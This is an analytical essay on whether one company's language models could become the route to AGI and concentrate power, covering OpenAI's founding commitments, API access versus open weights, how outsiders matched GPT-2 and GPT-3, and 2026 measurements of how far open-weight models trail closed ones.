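# Power and politics if one company's language models become the route to AGI

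## Why control of the leading language models became a political question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and the best known of them have invested mostly in large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. If LLMs lead to AGI, and one company gets there well before anyone else, it would own a supply of skilled intellectual labour that it could copy at will and that no competitor or government could match. People who worry about this outcome most often have OpenAI in mind, though the argument applies to any company in that position.

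Definitions of AGI vary, and OpenAI alone has published two. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a later essay on its plans describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition is more useful for questions of power, because an AI that does most paid work will affect who gets money and who makes decisions, even if people disagree about whether it is smarter than a person.

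### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. If *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token, pretraining reduces the average of −log *p* over the whole text.

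OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text. GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise, translate and handle simple reading comprehension at a rudimentary level, without being trained specifically for those tasks. A plausible explanation is that the text contains examples of these tasks. For instance, a network that has learned some translation will be better at predicting how a translated sentence ends.

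A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning narrows that gap. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. At first the scores came largely from human raters, which helped OpenAI get from the original GPT-3 to ChatGPT. Later, developers relied heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and models trained this way became much better at working through long problems.

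The scaling hypothesis is the claim that applying more computing power (compute) and more data to much the same design will keep producing more general ability. Part of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2020: a model's prediction error falls smoothly, along a power law, as its size, data and compute grow. Under a power law, each further improvement of a given proportion requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount, which makes progress expensive. The laws describe only prediction error, so the claim that falling error will lead all the way to AGI is an extrapolation, and the hypothesis depends on it.

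OpenAI did not always believe this. In February 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Elon Musk that the field could not yet build AI because it lacked key ideas, and that massive computing clusters helped but "play a less important role". The change of view matters politically because it affects who can take part. A small group anywhere might get to AGI first if the bottleneck is ideas, but if it is compute, the contenders are whoever can pay for it. The most capable models at any time (frontier models) will then come from a few companies. But the hypothesis also implies that those companies would be easier to catch, because the method is broadly known and what followers lack is money.

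### A company founded against concentration

OpenAI began as an attempt to prevent another company from controlling AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, the year before. In February 2016 Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His remark is evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared, but it doesn't establish what DeepMind intended.

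Altman's first sketch of a plan for keeping AGI out of one company's control left the hard decisions to five people. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide when it was unclear what that required. He proposed Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself.

The public version, in December 2015, was more expansive. OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a non-profit whose researchers would publish their work and whose patents, if any, would belong to the world. Its backers had committed $1 billion. The founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and as broadly and evenly distributed "as possible", according to the version now on OpenAI's site. The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology,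 reads "as is possible safely". In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI likewise promised to share its plans and capabilities openly.

Greg Brockman, another founder, gave the reasoning in a draft reply to *Wired* in March 2016: if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. But in January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever had answered an essay against open-sourcing AI. The concern was that AI might improve very suddenly and that a safe AI might be harder to build than an unsafe one, in which case publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. Sutskever conceded that OpenAI should become less open as it approached AGI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied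 "Yup", so openness was a provisional policy from the first month.

OpenAI's 2018 charter turned these ideas into commitments. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It believed it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have influence, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

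These commitments are in tension, because a company that must lead to be useful, and that expects to publish less as it leads, is on course to gain the kind of advantage it was founded to keep anyone from having. The word "unduly" leaves open how much concentration is too much, and the charter names nobody outside the company to judge.

### From published weights to a paid interface

The practical question was what to do with the weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Once they are out, the developer cannot take them back. With GPT-2, OpenAI hesitated. It worried about malicious uses and at first released only a much smaller model, then larger ones in stages, and finally, having seen no significant misuse, the full weights. (By April 2026 Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, was calling the original worry "misplaced".)

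With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, on much the same design, and users could get it to do a new task by showing it a few examples. OpenAI (2020) offered it through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to the company's servers and receive text back. The company gave three reasons for this. Selling access would pay for research. Models of this size were too costly for most organisations to run, so an API would reach more of them than a download would. OpenAI could also cut off abusive customers, which it could not do with a published model.

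OpenAI licensed its language model to Microsoft in September 2020. Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive, while OpenAI (2020) left that word out of its own announcement and stressed that API customers would notice no change. Both accounts can be right, since a company can sell the use of a model to thousands of customers while giving only one of them the underlying technology. Other groups began building their own equivalents.

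The third of those reasons has held up fairly well. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. But a company that can disconnect a hacker can also disconnect a competitor, a newspaper or a government department. An API lets the public use a model while the company keeps control of it, and most of the political argument since 2020 has been about this difference between use and control.

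### The argument in four claims

The worry about a one-company route to AGI runs together several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. LLMs lead to AGI.
2. One company gets there well ahead of the others.
3. The others cannot catch up in time.
4. The lead gives the company power that nobody can check.

The feared outcome happens by this route only if all four claims hold. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 90% each, the result is about 66%. These figures are made up, but they show why people who disagree only modestly about each claim can disagree widely about the conclusion. Even a low overall probability isn't much comfort given what is at stake, and it covers only this route. One company might still be the first to have AGI if it came from some other kind of system.

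The meaning of "in time" in the third claim depends on the fourth. A six-month lead is harmless if turning AI into political power takes ten years, but it might be decisive if that takes three months.

The third claim also contains two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether others can copy the leader by downloading or stealing its weights, training on its outputs, or rebuilding its model from what it has published. The second is whether others can reach AGI independently, through their own language models or another kind of system. Secrecy and closed weights obstruct copying but do very little to stop a rival that has its own researchers, chips and research programme. A shortage of chips would hinder both routes. Evidence that a model is hard to copy is therefore only weak evidence that rivals won't catch up, since five companies could reach AGI in the same year without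 any of them copying another.

In its 2024 submission, OpenAI predicted that frontier capabilities which only a few actors hold at first "will eventually proliferate widely". The third claim conflicts with the "eventually" in that prediction.

### The worry inside the industry

In 2026 the most prominent person making this complaint was an industry insider, Altman. He wrote in *Our principles* that either a few companies controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would hold power in the future, or people would hold it in a decentralised way, and that the second was much better. Altman and Pachocki (2026) repeated the point in June in *Built for broad benefit*. They also expected AI systems doing AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, which is one way a leading company might increase its lead.

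Altman then raised the subject on Y Combinator's podcast in July. In August he told the podcast *Relentless* that it would be "very, very bad" for a single company or government to control AI, and described the current fight as one between AI authoritarianism and liberty. The same month, he told the interviewer David Senra that fear of losing control of AI could itself concentrate power, because frightened people would trade away liberty for safety (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*). Wheatley took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic and has pressed for stronger regulation. In September, Altman said AI could go very badly in two ways, because humans might lose control of it or it might concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. He saw only a "narrow middle path" between them (Scribner, 2026,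 *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*).

In mid-October Altman told his staff that the AI race could end in three ways, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*. In the first, which he reportedly favours, there would be an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would audit the strongest systems before release and control the world's use of compute, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). In the second, the leading laboratories would merge. In the third, one developer would build an AI that can improve itself, grow overwhelmingly rich from it and use the money to deprive everyone else of chips, or in his phrase to "melt everyone else's GPUs". This last scenario is close to the four claims above, and Altman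 called it terrible. He also told employees that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

Critics can reply that he runs one of the few companies that could end up in this position. News Anyway saw a "visible tension" between his warnings and OpenAI's practice of keeping its models proprietary. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and in 2026 it signed an industry letter asking US policymakers not to restrict such models. However, its most powerful models remain closed. The principles of April 2026 don't settle the matter either, because the fifth explicitly reserves the right to change course, as The Decoder pointed out.

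Altman's defence is that wide access and competition make open weights unnecessary. In an interview with the podcaster Raj Shamani, reported in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said that the world is better off with several AI efforts competing. That position is coherent, but it depends on competitors keeping up, and OpenAI is spending heavily to outpace them. His warnings also serve his interests, since they present OpenAI as the defender of liberty against a more cautious rival. They are poor evidence for any of the four claims, but they do show that the head of the company most often named in the argument accepts its premise that AI could give one firm this much power.

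He has also said why he thinks there are so many such firms. In remarks reported in Clubic's *« Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir »*, he said that founders come to trust only themselves to build AGI because the stakes look so high, and each then concludes that power must not concentrate in the other's hands. He was talking about Musk, but this also fairly describes his own email of May 2015.

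## How GPT-2 and GPT-3 were matched outside OpenAI

The history of GPT-2 and GPT-3 provides some evidence about the claim that others could not catch up in time. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for most of 2019 and never released the weights of GPT-3, and outsiders tried to replicate both models. These are probably the best-documented attempts to match one company's language models. Training was then cheap by today's standards and developers still published most of their methods, so these attempts are a better guide to how catching up works than to how long it would take now.

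### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper, code for generating text and the smallest version of the model, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model (1.5 billion parameters), the training code and the dataset out of concern that they could be used for misleading news, online impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce and publish the work, but said it hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

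Larger versions followed in May (355 million parameters) and August (774 million), and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI used the intervals to study misuse. But the delay became less useful as other groups caught up. By May OpenAI believed that many groups could train a model as good as the 355-million version, and it took this into account when it released that version. In August it reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had yet published a model of the full size. Some had deliberately held back, including the AI company Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, so other developers' restraint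 helped keep a full-size model from the public for the first six months.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to ending that restraint. He had never used this kind of network or Google's AI chips. When he asked for computing power, a Google programme for researchers lent him a cluster that he reckoned was more powerful than OpenAI's, and the training run took about a week. Leahy wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600–800 of his own money. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

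Leahy then found that his model was much worse than OpenAI's. Models are usually compared by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, the same quantity that pretraining reduces. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. On two other standard collections of text, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79 and 202.29. In his *Addendum*, Leahy attributed the gap to differences in training setup, since he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He had guessed settings that the paper left out, used a different method for adjusting the weights because the standard one needed too much memory, and collected his own data. He thought the faults were easy to fix but decided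 not to release the model.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better, though they had no experience of language modelling either. They started from the code of Grover, the Allen Institute team's model, and kept most of its settings. For data they followed OpenAI's recipe of collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. *OpenGPT-2* reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets and a training cost of about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights between OpenAI's August and November releases, so the public had a 1.5-billion-parameter model six to nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

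Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated groups could replicate the results whatever OpenAI released. Leahy's failure qualifies that a little, since he had the right size of model and enough hardware and still fell well short. The unpublished details therefore mattered, but withholding them delayed replication by months at most, and a team that could borrow somebody else's working code hardly needed them.

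### Four ways for a model to spread

GPT-3 was harder to match because it was so much larger that no student could expect to borrow enough chips to train it. The fullest account of how others caught up is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He did case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which meant a dense network (one that uses all its parameters on every token) trained to predict text using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. The other two models were clearly weaker, but he thought they were instructive.

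By diffusion Cottier meant a developer acquiring any product of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset, code or an idea. He looked at four mechanisms:

- Open publication, where the original developers make the thing public or let somebody else do so.
- Replication, where another group trains a model from scratch with an identical design and gets within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.
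- Incremental research, where a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery, where two groups arrive at the same idea independently.

Strict replication was rare. Until May 2022, almost everyone who had a GPT-3-like model had developed it through incremental research. A company that can afford to copy GPT-3 would usually rather spend the money on something slightly better, so the date of the first faithful copy is a poor measure of when rivals caught up.

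Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they didn't seem to have mattered for these models. That was reasonable for his sample, but it doesn't generalise far. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. People also change employers and take what they know with them. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of DeepMind's paper on its rival to GPT-3, had joined from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, and that GPT-3 then gave the work an extra push inside the organisation.

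### Seven months to a better model, two years to a copy

DeepMind's response to GPT-3 was Gopher, a better model that finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind didn't publish the results until December 2021, so anyone relying on public announcements in mid-2021 would have overestimated OpenAI's lead over DeepMind. Cottier estimated that OpenAI had delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper by about four months. If so, the gap between the two models was at least 11 months.

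Meta AI Research was the first group to set out explicitly to replicate GPT-3, succeed and publish, though its success is debatable. It published OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks. This only just met Cottier's threshold for replication, which he had chosen partly because Meta's own paper called the two models comparable. Practitioners complained that OPT was much worse in use. Cottier later accepted this and said that if he started again, he probably wouldn't count it as a successful replication. By that stricter standard, nobody in his study had replicated GPT-3, although several companies had surpassed it.

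Cottier compared the resources behind the two models as follows. The ranges are his 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Compute for the whole project | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The total project costs are less certain than the costs of the final runs. Cottier estimated the totals by multiplying the cost of the final run by about three (range two to five) to allow for experiments and failed attempts. He based that factor on his own intuition and one expert's opinion, so the totals can't show whether Meta needed fewer failed attempts than OpenAI.

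He also put the length of Meta's project at 78 days, so most of the 23-month lag had passed before Meta began. By 2022, a well-funded company that wanted a copy could make one in under three months. The lag mainly reflects how long it took for someone with enough money to decide that a public copy was worth having.

Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, though Cottier thought that hundreds or thousands of people could get them this way. BLOOM, released in the summer of 2022, was the first model of this class that anyone could download. It was similar to GPT-3 but not a replica. It came from a collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, and French state agencies contributed computing time worth over $3 million. Running such a model cost far less than building it. Cottier calculated that a user could generate 150 million words in a day with BLOOM for about $240 of computing,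 compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Running BLOOM independently also took some skill, however.

### What made the copy cheaper

OPT-175B's final run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, and better chips explain much of the difference. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100. Because Meta trained its model later, it could use the V100's successor, the A100, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work at a similar rental price.

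Training had also become easier. Splitting a model of this size across hundreds of chips without leaving most of them idle is a difficult engineering problem, and by 2021 Nvidia and others had published methods and free software for doing it. Nvidia's software, Megatron-LM, came from the same project as the company's 8.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Meta used it for OPT-175B, and BLOOM's developers used it too. Because Nvidia sells chips, it has good commercial reasons to help people train large models, whatever OpenAI might prefer. Cottier calls this sort of process a diffusion cascade, in which tools, datasets and smaller models spread first and make it easier to build a large model that hasn't been released.

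In March 2022, too late for Meta to benefit, DeepMind published new scaling laws showing that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Cottier calculated from the new laws that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.17 trillion tokens, should reach GPT-3's prediction error with 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third as many. Equal prediction error doesn't guarantee equal performance on particular tasks, but this is a large reduction from one published paper, and an example of a rival's research making OpenAI's model easier to match.

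### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Meanwhile, EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy co-founded, had been trying to replicate GPT-3 in the open so that outside researchers would have large models to study. In February 2022 it announced GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The model was trained with a little under a third of the compute used for GPT-3, and it performed worse.

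The volunteers seem to have been short of chips more than skill. The cloud company CoreWeave donated their computing, and they spent almost nothing themselves. Cottier's simple model of a training budget shows how money and skill trade off:

*Q* = (*B* / *c*) × *U* / (*KD*)

Here *Q* is the compute used in the final run, *B* the budget and *c* the rental price of one operation if the chips always ran at full speed. *U* is the fraction of full speed the team achieves, *K* the ratio of all the compute it uses to the compute in the final run, and *D* the fraction of the normal rental price it pays (*D* does not stand for data here). At 2022 prices, replicating GPT-3 for $1 million required *U*/(*KD*) to be at least about 0.82. A team would just meet this requirement, with 0.83, if it kept its chips at half speed, used only as much compute on preparation as on the final run and owned its hardware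 at 30% of the rental price, but few teams could do all three. With $10 million the requirement fell to 0.08, which a team could meet at 30% of full speed, with five times the final run's compute in total and an ordinary discount for long rental.

Cottier allowed for a good deal of error in these figures and concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 on about $2 million, but that four people with two years' experience between them could have done it on about $10 million. GPT-NeoX-20B's developers ran their chips at about 38% of full speed, so they had more than enough skill to do it on the larger budget, but they didn't have the money. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model up to then had come from a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million, working alone or with universities or a state.

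Code and data mattered less. Cottier guessed that if code for training a model like GPT-3 had been public, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner (one to six months) and Meta about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). Meta would have saved less time because it had more engineers to write its own code. The lack of a large dataset, and of code for preparing one, delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks (one to ten). EleutherAI built its own dataset without funding and published it, and Meta then used part of it for OPT-175B. Raw training data for a GPT-3-like model cost about $660,000 and labour about $1.7 million. Cottier put the total cost of compute at 31 times the cost of data and 16 times the cost of labour, though his labour figure excludes the cost of recruiting people good enough to do the work.

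This suggests that with free code and data, EleutherAI's model would have arrived perhaps three months earlier but been no larger. OpenAI's secrecy about its code made a small difference, and its secrecy about its data mattered even less. OpenAI's paper had already disclosed the details of the design and many of the training settings, which EleutherAI used because it couldn't afford to search for better ones. Cottier estimates that publishing every such setting cuts the cost of a replication by about 8%, with a range from 1% to 20%.

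### What DeepMind and Google were missing

DeepMind and Google had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, so none of these obstacles explains why they didn't. Cottier concluded that they hadn't grasped how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. A former Google engineer told him that research labs like Google's clearly had the resources to make an equivalent before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

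The doubt was understandable. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and many people expected returns to diminish. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that they didn't, which surprised most observers, including him. Once OpenAI had shown this, DeepMind, which was already interested, had a better model in seven months. Google's own research groups, then separate from DeepMind, took about 18 months to produce PaLM, which was clearly stronger than GPT-3. Cottier doubts that anything else OpenAI published made much difference to either of them.

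This affects whether one company can keep the route to AGI to itself. OpenAI's advantage over its richest competitors was knowing that a very expensive project would succeed, which is hard to keep secret while selling the product. A customer who uses GPT-3 through an API can't see its weights or training code but learns that it works, and so does Google. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up its competitors, ahead of donated computing and free software. A company that wanted to protect this kind of knowledge would have to give up the revenue and attention that come with showing the model publicly, or use it only internally.

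Many more people now accept the value of scale, so doubt about it mostly no longer delays rivals. Other things being equal, that should shorten lags. But one company may believe in some other insight that the rest don't, and GPT-3 shows that even rivals with much more money can overlook one for a while.

### How long GPT-3 would have taken without OpenAI's papers

The study's most relevant estimate here is how long it would have taken somebody else to come up with either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities if OpenAI had never published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws. Cottier's best guess was 6 months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

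If that is about right, OpenAI was early but not indispensable. Several companies could have built a model like GPT-3, and at least one had already started working toward it. This evidence concerns rivals developing the technology independently, which secrecy does less to prevent than any other way of catching up.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this estimate. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't published, and Cottier chose the interval by judgement rather than a statistical procedure. The range runs from one month to 18 months, and leads of those lengths would have quite different political consequences. Cottier's estimate is also for a case where only the papers are missing, and GPT-2 and the former OpenAI staff at DeepMind are still there. Without OpenAI at all, the discoveries might well have taken longer. And the estimate is for the first rival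 to make either discovery, so it doesn't follow that every rival would have caught up in six months.

The study took Cottier about 500 hours, in which he read public sources and consulted some 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience of building language models. He warns that many of his figures are uncertain by a factor of ten, that he generalises from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of his main conclusions rest more on logical argument and intuition than on hard evidence. There are also small inconsistencies, such as the time EleutherAI saved by borrowing GPT-3's settings, which he puts at a month in his summary and two weeks in the longer write-up. The dates, the sizes of the models and the list of who built them are firm, and they establish that a rival passed GPT-3 within a year of its publication. They also suggest, less firmly, that for two years every publicly known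 model of GPT-3's class was backed by a company with more than $10 million, though that company could be a start-up such as Israel's AI21 Labs. His estimates of cause and effect, including the six months, are informed guesses, though he had studied the question more closely than most people.

### What no longer holds

Old models keep getting cheaper to reproduce. By May 2024, software by the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, on a single server with eight A100 chips (Willison, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024). But reproducing a five-year-old model gives a follower no power. The cost of matching the frontier matters politically, and it has risen, since leading companies now spend far more on a training run than the $12 million that GPT-3 took. A sevenfold saving made a $12 million run one that many companies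 could afford. The same saving on a hypothetical $1 billion run would still leave a bill of about $140 million, and the follower would again have had to wait two years for it, by which time the leader would have moved on.

Fewer groups can therefore follow the leader now. Students could match GPT-2, and a consortium with state support could build something like GPT-3, but a comparable effort at today's frontier needs the budget of a very large company or a government. Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle, which is probably even more true now than it was in 2022. He also found that the richest rivals could catch up in well under two years. That finding depends less on the cost, because companies like Google can still pay it.

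Publication practices have also changed. In every case Cottier studied, the developers had openly described their design, training process and settings. He gave a 70% chance that the top three companies would publish less from then on, because he expected them to protect their technical lead and commercial secrets and to worry about regulation and misuse. If they publish less, a follower loses the published guidance that EleutherAI and Meta had, and has to rely on hiring people or running its own experiments. GPT-3 was also made by pretraining alone, so its history can't show how easily a rival could match the reinforcement learning that developers now add.

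## How far followers trail today, and what they depend on

The first downloadable model comparable to GPT-3 appeared about two years after it. By 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by three to ten months, depending on the measure. The gap shrank even though the leading companies publish less than OpenAI did in 2020 and spend far more. One reason is that followers can now learn directly from the leaders' models, so they could fall further behind if the leaders find a way to stop this.

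### Measuring a lag

A follower's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the follower's present score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

In April 2026, for instance, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on a strict comparison Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores are uncertain by several points. If we treat the two models as tied, the lag falls to a little over four months, counted from December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than both.

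Epoch repeated this sort of calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. Its test was generous, counting an open model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

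In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points. The later estimate of four months is well inside that interval, and Epoch changed its method somewhat between the two, so the increase is only weak evidence that followers are falling further behind. The lag also varies a lot between models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B for a while matched the best closed model.

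All these figures compare the best open model with the best closed one, whoever made them. They don't measure China's lag behind the US or OpenAI's lead over Google or Anthropic, which is usually smaller because the top US companies keep overtaking one another. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. This gap presumably differs from the one between open and closed models partly because Meta's models count as open but not as Chinese.

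### Why a gap in points doesn't give a lag in months

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap measure different things. Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. One reason for the mismatch is that the generous rule about ties shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the gap in points. Another is that the frontier moves in jumps, so the same number of points can take a few weeks or most of a year.

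If a closed model 20 points better than anything else came out tomorrow, the gap would immediately grow from 8 points to 28, but the lag would still be four months and would then grow by only one day per day until a follower caught up. A lag in months is therefore a poor way to detect a sudden jump by one developer, which is the event that people worried about one-company control have in mind.

The points aren't a fixed unit either. The gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 was nearly 6 points in Epoch's October 2025 table and under 3 in its May 2026 table, probably because Epoch had re-estimated the index with new results.

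Epoch's lag is also backward-looking. It measures the age of the closed models that today's open ones have matched, but the political question is how long followers will take to match today's best closed model. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 also distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Nobody can observe the forward-looking gap until it has closed. If followers are about to lose some of what has kept them close, the past lag will understate the future one.

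### Public tests flatter the followers

Developers sometimes train on the questions in public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident, while private benchmarks keep their questions hidden. A 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On that evidence, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag on both kinds of benchmark was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since.

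Epoch accepts the general point and lists open models' weaker performance on private benchmarks as a reason its own estimate of four months may be too low. But the private benchmarks could overstate the lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Some private tests have also been partly exposed to closed developers, which would let closed models pass each threshold early and make the lag look longer. Neither problem obviously explains a twofold difference, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth.

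Lags on tests of particular skills mostly fall between the public and private figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks as of October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). It gives about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

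All these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside the company can test. Epoch notes that closed developers don't always release their most capable systems. DeepMind said nothing publicly about Gopher for a year, which made OpenAI's lead look larger than it was. Today, a leader could instead be further ahead than its products suggest.

Around the end of November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind. It started from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and added an allowance for new US limits on chips and on using US models to train others. It also cited Epoch's six to seven months as a gap in intelligence generally, though Epoch had measured only cyber tasks. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score, Anthropic's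 Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, but the index had recently changed its method in ways that put Chinese models somewhat further behind. Nine months is a reasonable guess about where the gap is heading, but nobody has yet measured a gap of that size.

### What followers do for themselves

Open developers have far less compute than the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Yet open developers trail by much less than they would if compute were all that mattered, as a simple reading of the scaling hypothesis implies.

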